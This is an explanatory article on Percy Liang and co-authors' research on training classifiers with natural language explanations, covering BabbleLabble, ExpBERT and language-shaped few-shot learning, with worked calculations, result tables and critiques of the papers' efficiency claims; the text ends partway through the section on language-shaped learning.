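# Percy Liang's work on learning from natural language explanations and language supervision

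## Labels, explanations and Liang's case for supervising in language

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning and natural language processing. Between 2017 and 2022, he and a changing group of students and colleagues worked on language supervision, which means training a model on what people say about its examples as well as the correct answers. Three systems form the core of this work. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Varma and colleagues, 2018) introduced BabbleLabble, which turns explanations into training labels. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) used explanations as features of a text, and *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) used descriptions as training targets for images. Liang is an author of all three papers but the first author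 of none, so their claims are joint claims, and he has said less in his own name.

Supporters of language supervision claim that it makes learning more data-efficient, so a model should need fewer labeled examples to reach a given accuracy. They also claim that it makes models more interpretable, because people who teach in sentences should find it easier to read, check and correct what the model relies on.

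### What a label leaves open

A sentence in Hancock and colleagues' data begins "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen were spotted in New York City". The task is to decide whether it suggests that the two are married. This is an example of relation extraction, which means deciding from a text whether two named things stand in a given relation. The usual approach is to collect thousands of such sentences, have people label each one "married" or "not married", and let an algorithm search for a rule that reproduces the labels.

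The label "married" is correct here, but it doesn't show which words in the sentence justify it. The full sentence has 23 words, including "wife", "spotted" and "Monday", and a rule based on any one of these would fit the example. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes this as a credit assignment problem, in which many features of an example could be responsible for its label and the algorithm needs a lot of data to identify which ones are. The "Monday" rule can be ruled out only with more sentences that mention Monday but no marriage.

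Suppose the person adds a reason, that the words "his wife" come right before the second name. This is a natural language explanation, and it narrows the search to two words and a position. A semantic parser, a program that turns sentences into executable logical expressions, can convert the explanation into a test that returns true whenever "his wife" comes right before the second name. The test works on sentences that nobody has labeled, but it can be wrong. Given "Smith greeted Jones and his wife Anna", it would label Smith and Anna as married, although Anna is Jones's wife.

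Semantic parsers can handle only wording that their designers foresaw. *Learning from Language*, a 2020 Stanford AI Lab blog post by co-authors of Liang's, gives two examples. A parser can translate "A and B went on honeymoon" into a search for the word "honeymoon" between the two names, but "A and B are in love" has no such translation.

Murty and colleagues use the honeymoon example to explain a loss of control. In older machine learning, a programmer could add a feature to the model for whether a couple went on a honeymoon. A neural network builds its own representation of the input, the list of numbers by which it encodes a sentence or an image, and there is no obvious place to add such a hint. The hint is an inductive bias, something that makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner has inductive biases, but in Murty and colleagues'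 account, the move to neural networks left developers with less control over them.

One more term is necessary for reading the results. Only about 8% of the pairs in the marriage data are couples, so a program that always answers "not married" is right 92% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the program's "married" answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of real couples that it finds):

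F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The papers report F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose 1,000 pairs of people include 80 married couples, and a program answers "married" 120 times and is right 60 times. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 is 60. A program that always answers "not married" finds no couples and gets an F1 of 0.

### The bandwidth argument

Hancock and colleagues argue for explanations in terms of bandwidth, the amount of information a person passes to the learning algorithm. Their argument has three premises, some more secure than others.

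The first is that a yes/no label carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. This is simple mathematics, and for lopsided data the true figure is lower. If a share p of the examples is positive, the average information per label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With p = 0.08, the first term is 0.08 × 3.64 = 0.29 and the second is 0.92 × 0.12 = 0.11, so a label carries about 0.40 bit on average. A "married" label carries 3.64 bits, while a "not married" label, which the annotator gives 92% of the time, carries 0.12. At the average rate, all 22,055 training labels in Murty and colleagues' version of the marriage task add up to about 8,900 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

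The second premise is that writing down a reason should take an annotator little extra time, because someone who has labeled a sentence has already read and understood it. Zaidan and colleagues measured something close to this in 2007, when they asked four people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, sometimes while also highlighting the phrases that supported the verdict. Three of the four took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long per unit of text when they also highlighted several phrases in each review, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The study was small, with only 50 reviews per condition, and two of the four annotators had co-written the paper. But Hancock and colleagues found a similar ratio for written explanations, 30 of which took as long to collect as 60 labels. The premise holds up reasonably well for reading tasks. It is less obvious for judgments that people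 make at a glance and struggle to justify, such as recognizing a face.

The third premise is that the reason carries much more information than the label. The papers offer an intuition for this but no measurement. A rough calculation shows why the intuition is attractive. BabbleLabble's parser has 200 rule templates, and picking out one of 200 equally likely templates takes 7.6 bits. An average label on the marriage task carries 0.40 bit, so one template carries as much information as 19 labels, and a typical explanation uses several templates and fills them with particular words. If giving a label with an explanation takes as long as giving two plain labels, the explanation only has to carry more information than one extra label.

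The weak point of the bandwidth argument is that it counts how much information an explanation can carry, not how much of that information concerns the task. A long sentence about Brady's career contains plenty of bits, none of which help to recognize a marriage. The thirtieth annotator to mention "his wife" adds almost nothing to what the first provided. An explanation that the parser cannot read provides no information, however good it is. To test whether the content matters, Murty and colleagues replaced words in their explanations with random words, and the benefit disappeared on a task about chemicals and diseases. The bandwidth argument therefore gives a reason to expect that explanations could be worth many labels, but how many they are worth in practice has to be measured, and it depends as much on the method used to interpret them as on the people who write them.

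### Four things a person can supply

"Learning from explanations" covers several kinds of input, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest form of supervision is a label, followed by highlighted words, which Zaidan and colleagues called rationales. The review *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) uses the name "highlights" instead, following an argument that "rationale" suggests human-like intent where there may be none. An annotator who highlights "his wife" in the Brady sentence has given much of the explanation for its label. But highlights can't show that a word is missing. Hancock and colleagues' annotators sometimes labeled a pair "not married" because the sentence contained no word such as "husband" or "wife".

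An explanation of a single example can express counts, distances and alternatives. Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, whose work preceded BabbleLabble, describe someone who says "this is a phishing email because it asks for your bank account number". The sentence justifies the label for one email, and the learner has to work out how broadly the reason applies.

General statements about a task, such as "Married couples typically go on honeymoons," don't refer to any particular example. Another, from Mu and colleagues, is that a robin is a bird with a red belly and brown feathers. Someone who learns this learns about robins, and also learns that belly and feather color are worth looking at in unfamiliar birds. That second lesson is an inductive bias, and it applies to classes other than robins. People write general statements once per task or class, while the number of explanations of single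 examples grows with the number of examples.

In practice the last two kinds overlap. Murty and colleagues wrote their general statements by looking at sampled training examples and explaining the label of each. For their bird experiments, Mu and colleagues took captions that crowdworkers had written about individual photographs and grouped them by species, so the grouped captions included remarks that were true of one photograph but not of the species.

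In all of this work, people give language to a model. A separate line of research trains models to *produce* explanations, so that a user can see a stated reason next to an answer. Both lines of research use the word "explanation" and appeal to interpretability, but their claims require different evidence. When a person supplies "his wife" as a reason, everyone can read what went into the training, but this doesn't show whether the trained model relies on those words.

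### What Liang wanted from language

Liang has described a wider purpose for the work than saving annotators' time. In 2017 he submitted a research plan on AI safety to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), he intended to begin with a subset of four topics. Three were robustness against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), verification that machine learning software does what its designers intend, and models that estimate their own uncertainty. The fourth was "natural language" supervision, which the page describes as using languages such as English "in dialogue to specify rewards and goals".

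The grant provided $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 to support Liang and about three graduate students. It followed a $25,000 planning grant in March. Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the whole agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with him about which problems and approaches were most promising. They attributed this to differing intuitions and decided to leave the agenda open instead of negotiating a fixed one. They also recorded that Liang had once overcome program officer Daniel Dewey's doubts about a line of research. Two technical advisers recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of it. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $1,500,000 over three years for his safety research.

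BabbleLabble, ExpBERT and language-shaped learning share a theme with this plan, but it would be a mistake to read them as products of it. The acknowledgments in the three papers name many funders, but not Open Philanthropy. All three systems train classifiers, so they do not test the part of the plan about rewards and goals. A reward is the score that a system learns to maximize, and telling a machine in English what to aim for is much more ambitious than telling it why two people count as married.

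A project from just before the grant began comes closer to dialogue. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) built a block world called Voxelurn that at first accepted only a small programming language. Users taught it new commands by defining them in terms of old ones. For example, they could define "add brown top 3 times" as "repeat 3 [add brown top]", and after enough such definitions "add palm tree" became a command. From each definition the system worked out which parts were replaceable, such as the number and the color. Over three days 42 people built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, and by the end 85.9% of the last 10,000 accepted commands used language that users had taught. Wang and colleagues argue that a definition is a much stronger signal than a demonstration, because the system does not have to infer the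 generalization from many structures of different sizes. Liang kept up this interest, and the abstract for his September 2020 talk, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Percy Liang* (2020), calls learning interactively from users a "new promising paradigm".

Liang states his motive most clearly in an undated talk abstract, *Adversaries, Extrapolation, and Language*. He describes machine learning systems as brittle, doing well on benchmarks but generalizing poorly beyond them, and proposes natural language "as a means of providing stronger supervision" as one of two ways to improve them. His examples are BabbleLabble's explanations and the definitions in Voxelurn, and he adds that the work is far from a complete solution. On this view, explanations are meant partly to steer the model toward the right rule, so that it still works when the data change. This is a more ambitious goal than reducing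 the number of labels needed, and an F1 score on test sentences from the same source as the training data cannot confirm that explanations achieve it.

In December 2018, Liang gave an invited talk, *Natural Language Supervision*, at a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organizers, Srivastava, Labutov and colleagues, hoped in *Learning by Instruction* that end users would come to teach machines much as people teach one another. On 18 March 2019, Liang spoke at the *2019 HAI Symposium*, which launched Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, sharing a fifteen-minute slot with two other speakers. According to The Gradient's summary in *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium*, he argued that it is easier to explain what a prime number is than to show someone millions of numbers and say which are prime.

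Prime numbers are a very easy case because their definition classifies every number, so a learner that can apply it needs no labels. Likewise, in the Stanford AI Lab post's example, the phrase "at least 2 red squares" replaces an entire labeled dataset of colored shapes. But nobody can write one sentence that reliably identifies married couples in newspaper text. "His wife" is good evidence in the Brady sentence but misleading in the one about Smith and Jones, and many couples appear in the news without either word. A system that learns from such reasons has to combine many of them, all partial and some wrong.

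## 2018: BabbleLabble turns explanations into training labels

BabbleLabble handles partial and unreliable explanations by treating them as votes. A person explains a few dozen labels, and the program turns the explanations into labeling functions, small rules that each vote yes or no on an example or abstain. These functions label thousands of sentences that no annotator has read, and an ordinary classifier trains on those labels. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on many noisy labels that are easy to get instead of a few reliable ones.

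### One explanation, step by step

An annotator labels the Brady sentence "married" and explains that the words "his wife" are right before person 2. The semantic parser that reads this explanation is untrained and uses hand-written rules. These rules turn words into symbols, sort the symbols into types such as truth values and numbers, and combine neighboring symbols until one covers the whole explanation. The parser can skip words that it has no rule for, so a typo doesn't necessarily stop it.

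BabbleLabble's parser returns every reading that its rules allow, while most parsers are designed to find a single correct one. The phrase "right before" has two readings. One candidate function returns yes if "his wife" is immediately before the second name. The other treats "right" as a direction and returns yes if "his wife" is anywhere to the right of the second name.

A semantic filter then runs both candidates on the sentence the annotator was explaining. "His wife" appears to the left of Gisele Bündchen in that sentence, so the incorrect candidate abstains. The filter discards it because the annotator answered yes.

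Pragmatic filters use the remaining candidates' votes on the unlabeled data to remove functions that vote the same way on every example and functions that duplicate or closely track another. For instance, one annotator explained a "not married" label by noting that both names in the sentence were the same person. A misreading of this explanation tests only whether both names occur in the sentence, which is always true. If several candidates from one explanation remain, the program keeps the one that votes on the fewest examples.

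For the marriage task, which Hancock and colleagues call Spouse, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate functions, only 10% of which were correct translations. The semantic filter removed 19 and the pragmatic filters removed 118, leaving 19 functions, 84% of them correct. Since the program keeps at most one function per explanation, it kept none from 11 of the 30 explanations.

The "his wife" function votes on 22,195 unlabeled pairs of names. It correctly identifies a couple in "Both Bill and his wife Hillary smiled", an example from Hancock, Varma and colleagues' conference slides, *Babble Labble* (2018). It also wrongly labels Smith and Jones's wife Anna as a couple, and other functions have to outvote it to correct the error.

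### Weighing the votes

A simple majority vote would give a rule that is right 90% of the time no more say than one that barely beats a coin toss. BabbleLabble instead uses data programming, a method that Ratner, De Sa and colleagues introduced in *Data Programming* (2016). Liang was not an author of that paper, but they thank him in it for helpful conversations. In BabbleLabble's version, the probability of a table of votes Λ together with a list of true answers Y is

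p(Λ, Y) = (1/Z) exp( Σ [ aᵢVᵢⱼ + bᵢCᵢⱼ ] )

The sum runs over every function i and every example j. Vᵢⱼ is 1 if function i votes on example j, and Cᵢⱼ is 1 if that vote is correct; each is 0 otherwise. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight aᵢ sets how often a function votes, and bᵢ sets how accurate it is. A function with accuracy α has b = ln(α / (1 − α)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for an accuracy of 0.6.

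Suppose a function with accuracy 0.9 votes yes on a sentence, and two functions with accuracy 0.6 vote no. Assume that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and that the functions make their mistakes independently. If the true answer is yes, the first function is right and the other two are wrong. If it is no, the reverse holds:

yes: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

no: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

P(yes) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

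The aggregator's label therefore differs from the majority vote, and the classifier trains on the probability of 0.8, not on a rounded "yes". That probability depends heavily on the even starting odds. If only 8% of pairs are couples, as on the Spouse task, the same three votes give a probability of 26%. BabbleLabble's published model has no term for the share of positive examples, so it always starts from even odds.

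The program searches for the weights that make the observed votes most probable, without being given the accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A small calculation shows why this can work without true labels. The 0.9 function agrees with each of the others 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the two weaker ones agree with each other 52% of the time. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If the functions err independently, each of these differences equals the product of the two functions' values of 2α − 1, where α is a function's accuracy. For the best function, (2α − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so α = 0.9. The calculation must also assume that the functions beat chance, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same pattern of agreement.

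A model that assumes functions are independent can misjudge their accuracy when they are correlated. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019), which describes the software BabbleLabble uses for this step, gives an extreme case. Five functions always vote alike and are right half the time, while five independent ones are right 99% of the time. The model estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and of the other five at 50%. BabbleLabble faces this risk because people who explain marriages will mention wives repeatedly. Its model has no term for correlated functions and relies on the pragmatic filters to remove them.

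A theorem for data programming also shows that, with a fixed set of functions, the final classifier improves with more *unlabeled* data at the same rate as an ordinary classifier does with more labeled data. One of the conditions is that, once the functions' votes are known, the rest of the sentence gives no further information about the label. A sentence saying that a couple "tied the knot" breaks this condition if every function abstains on it, because the phrase still indicates that they married.

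Hancock and colleagues report no comparison with an unweighted vote, so it is hard to tell how much the weighting contributed to BabbleLabble's results. In the Snorkel paper, where researchers wrote the functions in code, weighting produced modest but useful gains, raising the final F1 from 52.8 to 54.2 on the marriage data and from 42.0 to 45.3 on a chemical–disease task.

The last step is a logistic regression classifier, which adds up weighted features of the words and grammar connecting the two names. It can use clues that no annotator mentioned. On the chemical–disease task, two of its most heavily weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", though none of those words appear in the explanations.

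### Results on three tasks

Besides Spouse, Hancock and colleagues tested two other relation extraction tasks. In Disease, the classifier decides whether a biomedical abstract suggests that a chemical causes a disease, and in Protein, it decides whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) influences a protein. They built the Protein task with OccamzRazor, a company working on Parkinson's disease. The table gives F1 scores for BabbleLabble with 30 explanations and for the same classifier trained on ordinary labels.

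| Training input | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
| 150 labels | 16.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – |

Matching the explanations took between 3,000 and 10,000 labels on Spouse, slightly more than 1,000 on Disease and slightly more than 150 on Protein.

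A program that answers yes to every example provides a baseline for these scores. It finds every true case, so its F1 depends only on how common true cases are. It would score about 15 on Spouse, 37 on Disease and 36 on Protein. The classifier trained on 60 Spouse labels had therefore learned almost nothing, while BabbleLabble's 50.1 is far above that baseline. On Disease, BabbleLabble used 30 explanations and beat the baseline by about five points.

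Hancock and colleagues also tried a neural network as the classifier. They chose logistic regression partly because it worked better for the label-only baselines when labels were few, so the choice did not unfairly favor BabbleLabble.

### Why wrong parses did so little harm

Removing or replacing parts of the system shows which of them matter.

| Version | Spouse | Disease | Protein | Average F1 |
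|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Perfect parser, simulated by hand | 49.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| No final classifier | 46.5 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Explanations as features | 33.9 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
| Explanations as features, perfect parser | 39.2 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| No filters | 15.7 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 31.2 |

A perfect parser would have added only 0.2 points on average, even though most of the real parser's output was wrong. The filters explain most of this, since they removed over 95% of the incorrect functions on all three tasks. A wrong parse rarely passes them because it has to label its own example correctly, must not give every example the same label, and must not duplicate another function. Without the filters, the score on Spouse falls to 15.7, about the same as always answering "married".

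The wrong functions that got through were mostly near misses, with an average accuracy within 2.5 points of the correct parses. Small changes to an annotator's rule can also make it more accurate. One explanation said that a pair was married because "husband" comes right before person 1, and the faithful translation was right 13.6% of the time. Changing "person 1" to "person 2" raised this to 66.2%. When Hancock and colleagues started from correct functions and changed one element at a time, they found a more accurate version in 57% of cases. That figure is probably too high, since they tried several versions of each function and scored them on the test set, where some will look better by luck. But it fits the parser result, because the original rules are rough and a slightly wrong version is often about as good.

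When an explanation yielded no correct function, the cause was usually wording that the parser's rules did not cover, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" instead of "X comes before Y". Another 4% of these explanations used concepts outside the grammar, and 2% contained a human error. The slides show a harder case. Given the sentence "Alice beat Bob in the annual office pool tournament", a person might say that the two sound like co-workers, but the parser has no concept of a co-worker. The annotators had seen a list of what the parser supports, with examples, so it would fail more often on people speaking freely than these figures suggest. ExpBERT later addressed this problem.

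### Labels or features

Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell had already trained a classifier on parsed explanations in *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (2017). They had crowdworkers describe seven kinds of email, such as meeting requests and reminders. Their system turned each statement into a yes/no feature of an email, such as whether its subject line contains a date. A classifier then learned from labeled emails how much weight to give each feature. The parser learned at the same time, by favoring interpretations that helped distinguish the classes. With ten labeled emails per concept, the average F1 was 59.8, compared with 45.5 for a classifier that used only the emails' words.

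BabbleLabble uses a parsed explanation as a labeling function rather than as a feature. As a feature, "his wife comes right before person 2" only adds a column to the few examples that already have labels, but as a labeling function it labels thousands of new examples. In Hancock and colleagues' experiments, scores with labeling functions could rise as they added unlabeled sentences, while scores with features stayed flat.

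Labeling functions beat features by an average of 9.5 points with the rule-based parser and 4.5 points with a perfect one. With the rule-based parser, the advantage was 16.2 points on Spouse but only 1.5 on Disease, where features did slightly better than labeling functions when the parses were perfect. Hancock and colleagues generated the features with their own parser, so they did not test Srivastava and colleagues' full system, in which the parser learns.

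Parsing errors do much more harm when explanations are used as features. A perfect parser raised the feature scores by 5.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues also found that better parsing improved concept learning. Their parser exactly matched the hand-written translation only about 30% of the time, and replacing its output with correct translations raised the average F1 from 59.8 to 64.1. The finding that a simple parser is good enough therefore applies to BabbleLabble's filters and votes, but not to every way of using explanations.

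### How much faster?

Hancock and colleagues claim in their abstract that users can train comparable classifiers "5–100× faster" with explanations. The slides more accurately describe this as a reduction in user inputs, by a factor of 100 on Spouse, 33 on Disease and 5 on Protein. Because 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, the speedup in time is about half as large, at least 50 times on Spouse, 17 on Disease and 2.5 on Protein. Crowdworkers on the marriage data averaged 10 seconds per label, according to Ratner and colleagues. At that rate, 30 explanations take about 10 minutes and 3,000 labels take more than eight hours.

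The saving on Spouse is still large, but the figure of at least 50 times leaves out some of the work. To decide which phrasings the parser should support, Hancock and colleagues first collected 500 explanations of marriage examples from crowdworkers. By their own figure of two labels per explanation, this took as long as collecting 1,000 labels. Counting all of that time toward Spouse would cut the saving to between 3 and 9 times, even without the programmers' hours. That is too harsh if many later tasks reuse the grammar, as Disease and Protein did without changes. But the largest saving comes from the one task whose explanations shaped the parser.

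The Disease figure has a different problem, which is that no annotator wrote the explanations while reading examples. The task requires expertise, so the explanations are English translations of Python labeling functions that researchers had already written for the Snorkel project. The result shows that the parser can recover rules from English, but little about how quickly people can supply good ones. Protein, which used domain experts with little programming experience, is the most realistic test and has the smallest saving.

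Hancock and colleagues also used labeled development sets to choose settings such as the learning rate. These sets had 2,796 examples for Spouse, 773 for Disease and 1,011 for Protein. The label-only baselines used the same sets, so the comparison is fair, but a user with only 30 explanations could not have reproduced it. The development labels could also have been used for training. On Protein, training on 1,000 labels scored 57.6, ten points higher than using the explanations. On Disease the two methods would have scored about the same, and on Spouse the explanations would still have scored clearly higher.

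Zhu, Shen and colleagues made this objection to weak supervision in general in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023). They tested five methods on eight language datasets, using a pretrained language model as the classifier. Without clean labels for choosing settings, none of the methods did noticeably better than training on the raw noisy labels. With more than about ten clean labels per class, training directly on those labels usually worked better than the weak supervision methods. The threshold does not apply to the table above, because they did not test BabbleLabble and a pretrained model needs far fewer labels than the classifiers of 2018. That lower need for labels does mean that an explanation replaces fewer of them as the underlying models improve.

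Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older benchmarks were too easy. They measured how many clean labels ordinary training needs to overtake weak supervision. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six older datasets, but more than 1,000 on two harder ones, with 31 and 77 classes. On a third harder dataset, of sentences from terms of service, more than 90% of the examples belong to a single class, and ordinary training never overtook weak supervision using the labels available. Spouse is just as lopsided, which helps to explain why explanations did so well there, because a random batch of 60 labels contains only about five couples. In the 2025 experiments, the weakly supervised models also used the clean labels, training on the noisy ones first and the clean ones afterwards. This is probably the sensible way to use explanations too.

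Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that enough true labels outperform explanations, and on every task the largest label set in their table beats the 30 explanations. They do not report results for 300 explanations, so the table shows how performance changes with the number of labels but not with the number of explanations.

### What a person can read

BabbleLabble's rules are easy to inspect. A user of the Spouse system could read all 19 functions in a few minutes, trace each one to the sentence it came from, and see that three of them do not match their explanations. Spotting these mismatches takes some ability to read code. The final classifier is also fairly transparent because it is a logistic regression with a visible weight for each phrase.

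But the rules only label the training data. The classifier makes the final decisions, and it learns its own features from that data, including phrases that nobody suggested. Hancock and colleagues count this as an advantage, and the 4.3 points that the classifier adds support them. As a result, though, deleting a bad rule and retraining might not remove the behavior if other rules or correlated phrases teach the classifier the same behavior.

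Hancock and colleagues did not measure whether people understand or correct a classifier trained from explanations better than one trained on labels. They had no participants predict its answers, look for its mistakes or repair it by rewriting an explanation. They came closest in a 2017 conference demonstration of *Babble Labble*, where visitors typed explanations and the program turned them into functions in real time and calculated the quality of the resulting system. The demonstration would have suited such a study, but the developers reported only how many labels the explanations replaced. On the project's code page, they call the software "a proof of concept" and say they plan no further updates.

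## 2020: explanations as text features and as training targets for images

BabbleLabble's parser could not interpret explanations such as "they are in love". Two short papers from July 2020, on ExpBERT by Murty and colleagues and on language-shaped learning by Mu and colleagues, connect language to data with neural networks instead of hand-written rules. In both, a model has to relate the words of an explanation to particular parts of an input, a difficulty that the 2020 Stanford AI Lab post on the two papers calls the grounding problem.

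### How ExpBERT compares an explanation with a sentence

Murty and colleagues built ExpBERT on BERT, a neural language model from Google. They first trained BERT for textual entailment on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies (entails) the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "She ate pizza" entails "She ate food".

Their explanations are templates with gaps for the two names, such as "{person 1}'s wife is {person 2}". The program fills in the names from the Brady sentence and gives BERT that sentence together with "Tom Brady's wife is Gisele Bündchen". A good entailment model should reject "Smith's wife is Anna" for the sentence about Smith, Jones and Anna, where the positional rule failed.

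BERT encodes each pair of sentence and explanation as a vector of 768 numbers. An ordinary entailment model has a final layer that turns this vector into probabilities, but ExpBERT leaves that layer out and keeps the vector. If I(x, e) is the vector for text x and explanation e, the program joins the vectors for all n explanations end to end:

v(x) = [ I(x, e₁), I(x, e₂), …, I(x, eₙ) ]

The 40 explanations for Spouse give 40 × 768 = 30,720 numbers. The program appends similar vectors for a short description of each possible relation and passes everything to a small classifier with at most one hidden layer. Training changes only this classifier, not BERT, so the program can compute all the vectors once in advance.

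The classifier has to learn from labeled examples whether an explanation counts for or against a marriage, so ExpBERT needs training labels, whereas BabbleLabble produces them. This lets ExpBERT use any statement worth checking as an explanation. For example, the Spouse list includes "{person 1} is a location", which helps because a location can't be a spouse.

### What the explanations added

Murty and colleagues tested ExpBERT on Spouse, Disease and TACRED, a larger dataset with 41 relations between people, organizations and other things. They wrote 40 explanations for Spouse, 28 for Disease and 128 for TACRED. The table gives F1 scores for models trained on all the labels.

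| What the classifier receives besides the relation vectors | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Word patterns from the explanations | 53.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 |
| Parser output, ExpBERT's explanations | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| Parser output, BabbleLabble's explanations | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| Vectors from randomized explanations | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| One probability per explanation | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
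| 768 numbers per explanation (ExpBERT) | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

Explanations raised the score by 10.6 points on Spouse, 2.7 on Disease and 3.2 on TACRED. Part of the gain on Spouse, unlike on Disease, doesn't depend on the explanations' meaning. When Murty and colleagues replaced the explanations' words with random ones, the Spouse score was still 3.5 points above the baseline, a third of the full gain. BERT processes the sentence again with each string of random words, so the extra vectors probably carry more information about the sentence.

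Given the same freely worded explanations, BERT's probabilities beat the parser's output by 4.8 points on Spouse. But the parser matched those probabilities when given the more mechanical explanations from 2018, which suit its grammar. ExpBERT's lead over the best parser version therefore depends on keeping 768 numbers per explanation, not just on freer wording.

Murty and colleagues also added the Spouse explanations one group at a time. Ten paraphrases of "they are married" raised the score by 2.3 points, and eight explanations about children and engagements added 1.8. Thirteen negative explanations, such as "{person 1} is the daughter of {person 2}", added 3.1, and nine miscellaneous ones, such as "{person 1} and {person 2} share a home", added 3.4. These figures depend on the order, but most of the gain came after the obvious explanations had been added. None of the 40 explanations mentions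 a honeymoon or being in love, so the experiment did not test the two examples that motivate the method.

For Disease, a reference database helped more than the explanations. Six yes/no features recording what the database lists about a chemical and a disease raised the score from 52.4 to 59.1, more than twice the gain from the 28 explanatory sentences.

The baseline is also weaker than it could be because it keeps BERT fixed, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune it, training the whole network further on the task. On TACRED, ExpBERT beat a larger, fine-tuned BERT by 1.5 points, about half its lead over the fixed baseline. Murty and colleagues don't report this comparison for Spouse or Disease. They didn't fine-tune ExpBERT either, because every example would have to pass through the network once for each explanation.

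### The claim of 20 times less data

Murty and colleagues claim in their abstract that ExpBERT matches the baseline "with 3–20x less labeled data". The 20 refers to Spouse, but the paper reports 2,000 labeled examples with explanations and 22,000 without, a factor of 11. The TACRED figures, 23,000 and 68,000, do give a factor of 3.

These counts leave out the validation labels (2,784 for Spouse and 22,631 for TACRED), which Murty and colleagues used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If both models had the full validation sets throughout, the totals are about 4,800 versus 24,800 labels on Spouse and 46,000 versus 91,000 on TACRED, so the factors fall to about 5 and 2.

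Explanations still save a lot of effort on Spouse. Each took a minute or less to write, so 40 took at most 40 minutes. Crowdworkers needed 10 seconds per label on the marriage data, and at that rate 20,000 labels would take about 56 hours. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and they knew how the system worked and had first sampled 50 training examples per class.

### Descriptions as training targets

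ExpBERT's explanations help only with the task they describe. Mu and colleagues wanted language that would also help with later tasks that have no written language of their own. They studied few-shot classification, learning to recognize a new class from a handful of examples. In their Birds test, the model receives one photograph of each of five species absent from training and must sort more photographs into those species. In ShapeWorld, a set of artificial images, it receives four pictures of a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and must decide whether another picture fits the concept.

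Their classifier is a prototype network. An image network f turns every picture into a representation, and the average of a class's K example pictures is its prototype:

cₙ = (1/K) Σ f(xₙₖ)

The classifier then compares a new picture x with each prototype, using a similarity score s:

P(class n | x) ∝ exp( s(cₙ, f(x)) )

With one photograph per species, the prototype is the representation of that photograph, so accuracy depends on whether f has learned to encode the features that distinguish bird species. A network that had learned to separate its training species partly by the backgrounds of their photographs would do badly on new species.

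Language-shaped learning adds an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that shapes the model but isn't the task it will be used for. During training, a decoder (a small recurrent network that produces text word by word) has to predict people's descriptions of a class from its prototype. Training minimizes

L = L_class + λ L_language, with L_language = − Σ log g(w | c̃ₙ)

Here g(w | c̃ₙ) is the probability that the decoder assigns to description w, and c̃ₙ is a prototype that averages all the class's pictures in the current training task. The weight λ was 20 for ShapeWorld and 5 for Birds. If the decoder gives the word "red" a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.30 to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The decoder can predict "red" for the right birds only if the representation contains their color, so training pushes f to encode color.

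After training, Mu and colleagues discard the decoder. The model classifies new pictures using only their representations, so it needs no descriptions of the new classes.

### Shaping or bottleneck

The main alternative was L3, which Andreas, Klein and Levine had designed for the same situation (*Learning with Latent Language*, 2017). At test time, one network proposes ten descriptions of the example pictures, and another picks the description that fits them best. The model then judges each new picture only by how well it matches that description, so the text is a bottleneck through which all information about the examples must pass.

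| Accuracy (%) | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 20 |
| Prototype network without language | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| L3 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Language-shaped learning | 67.3 | 61.2 |

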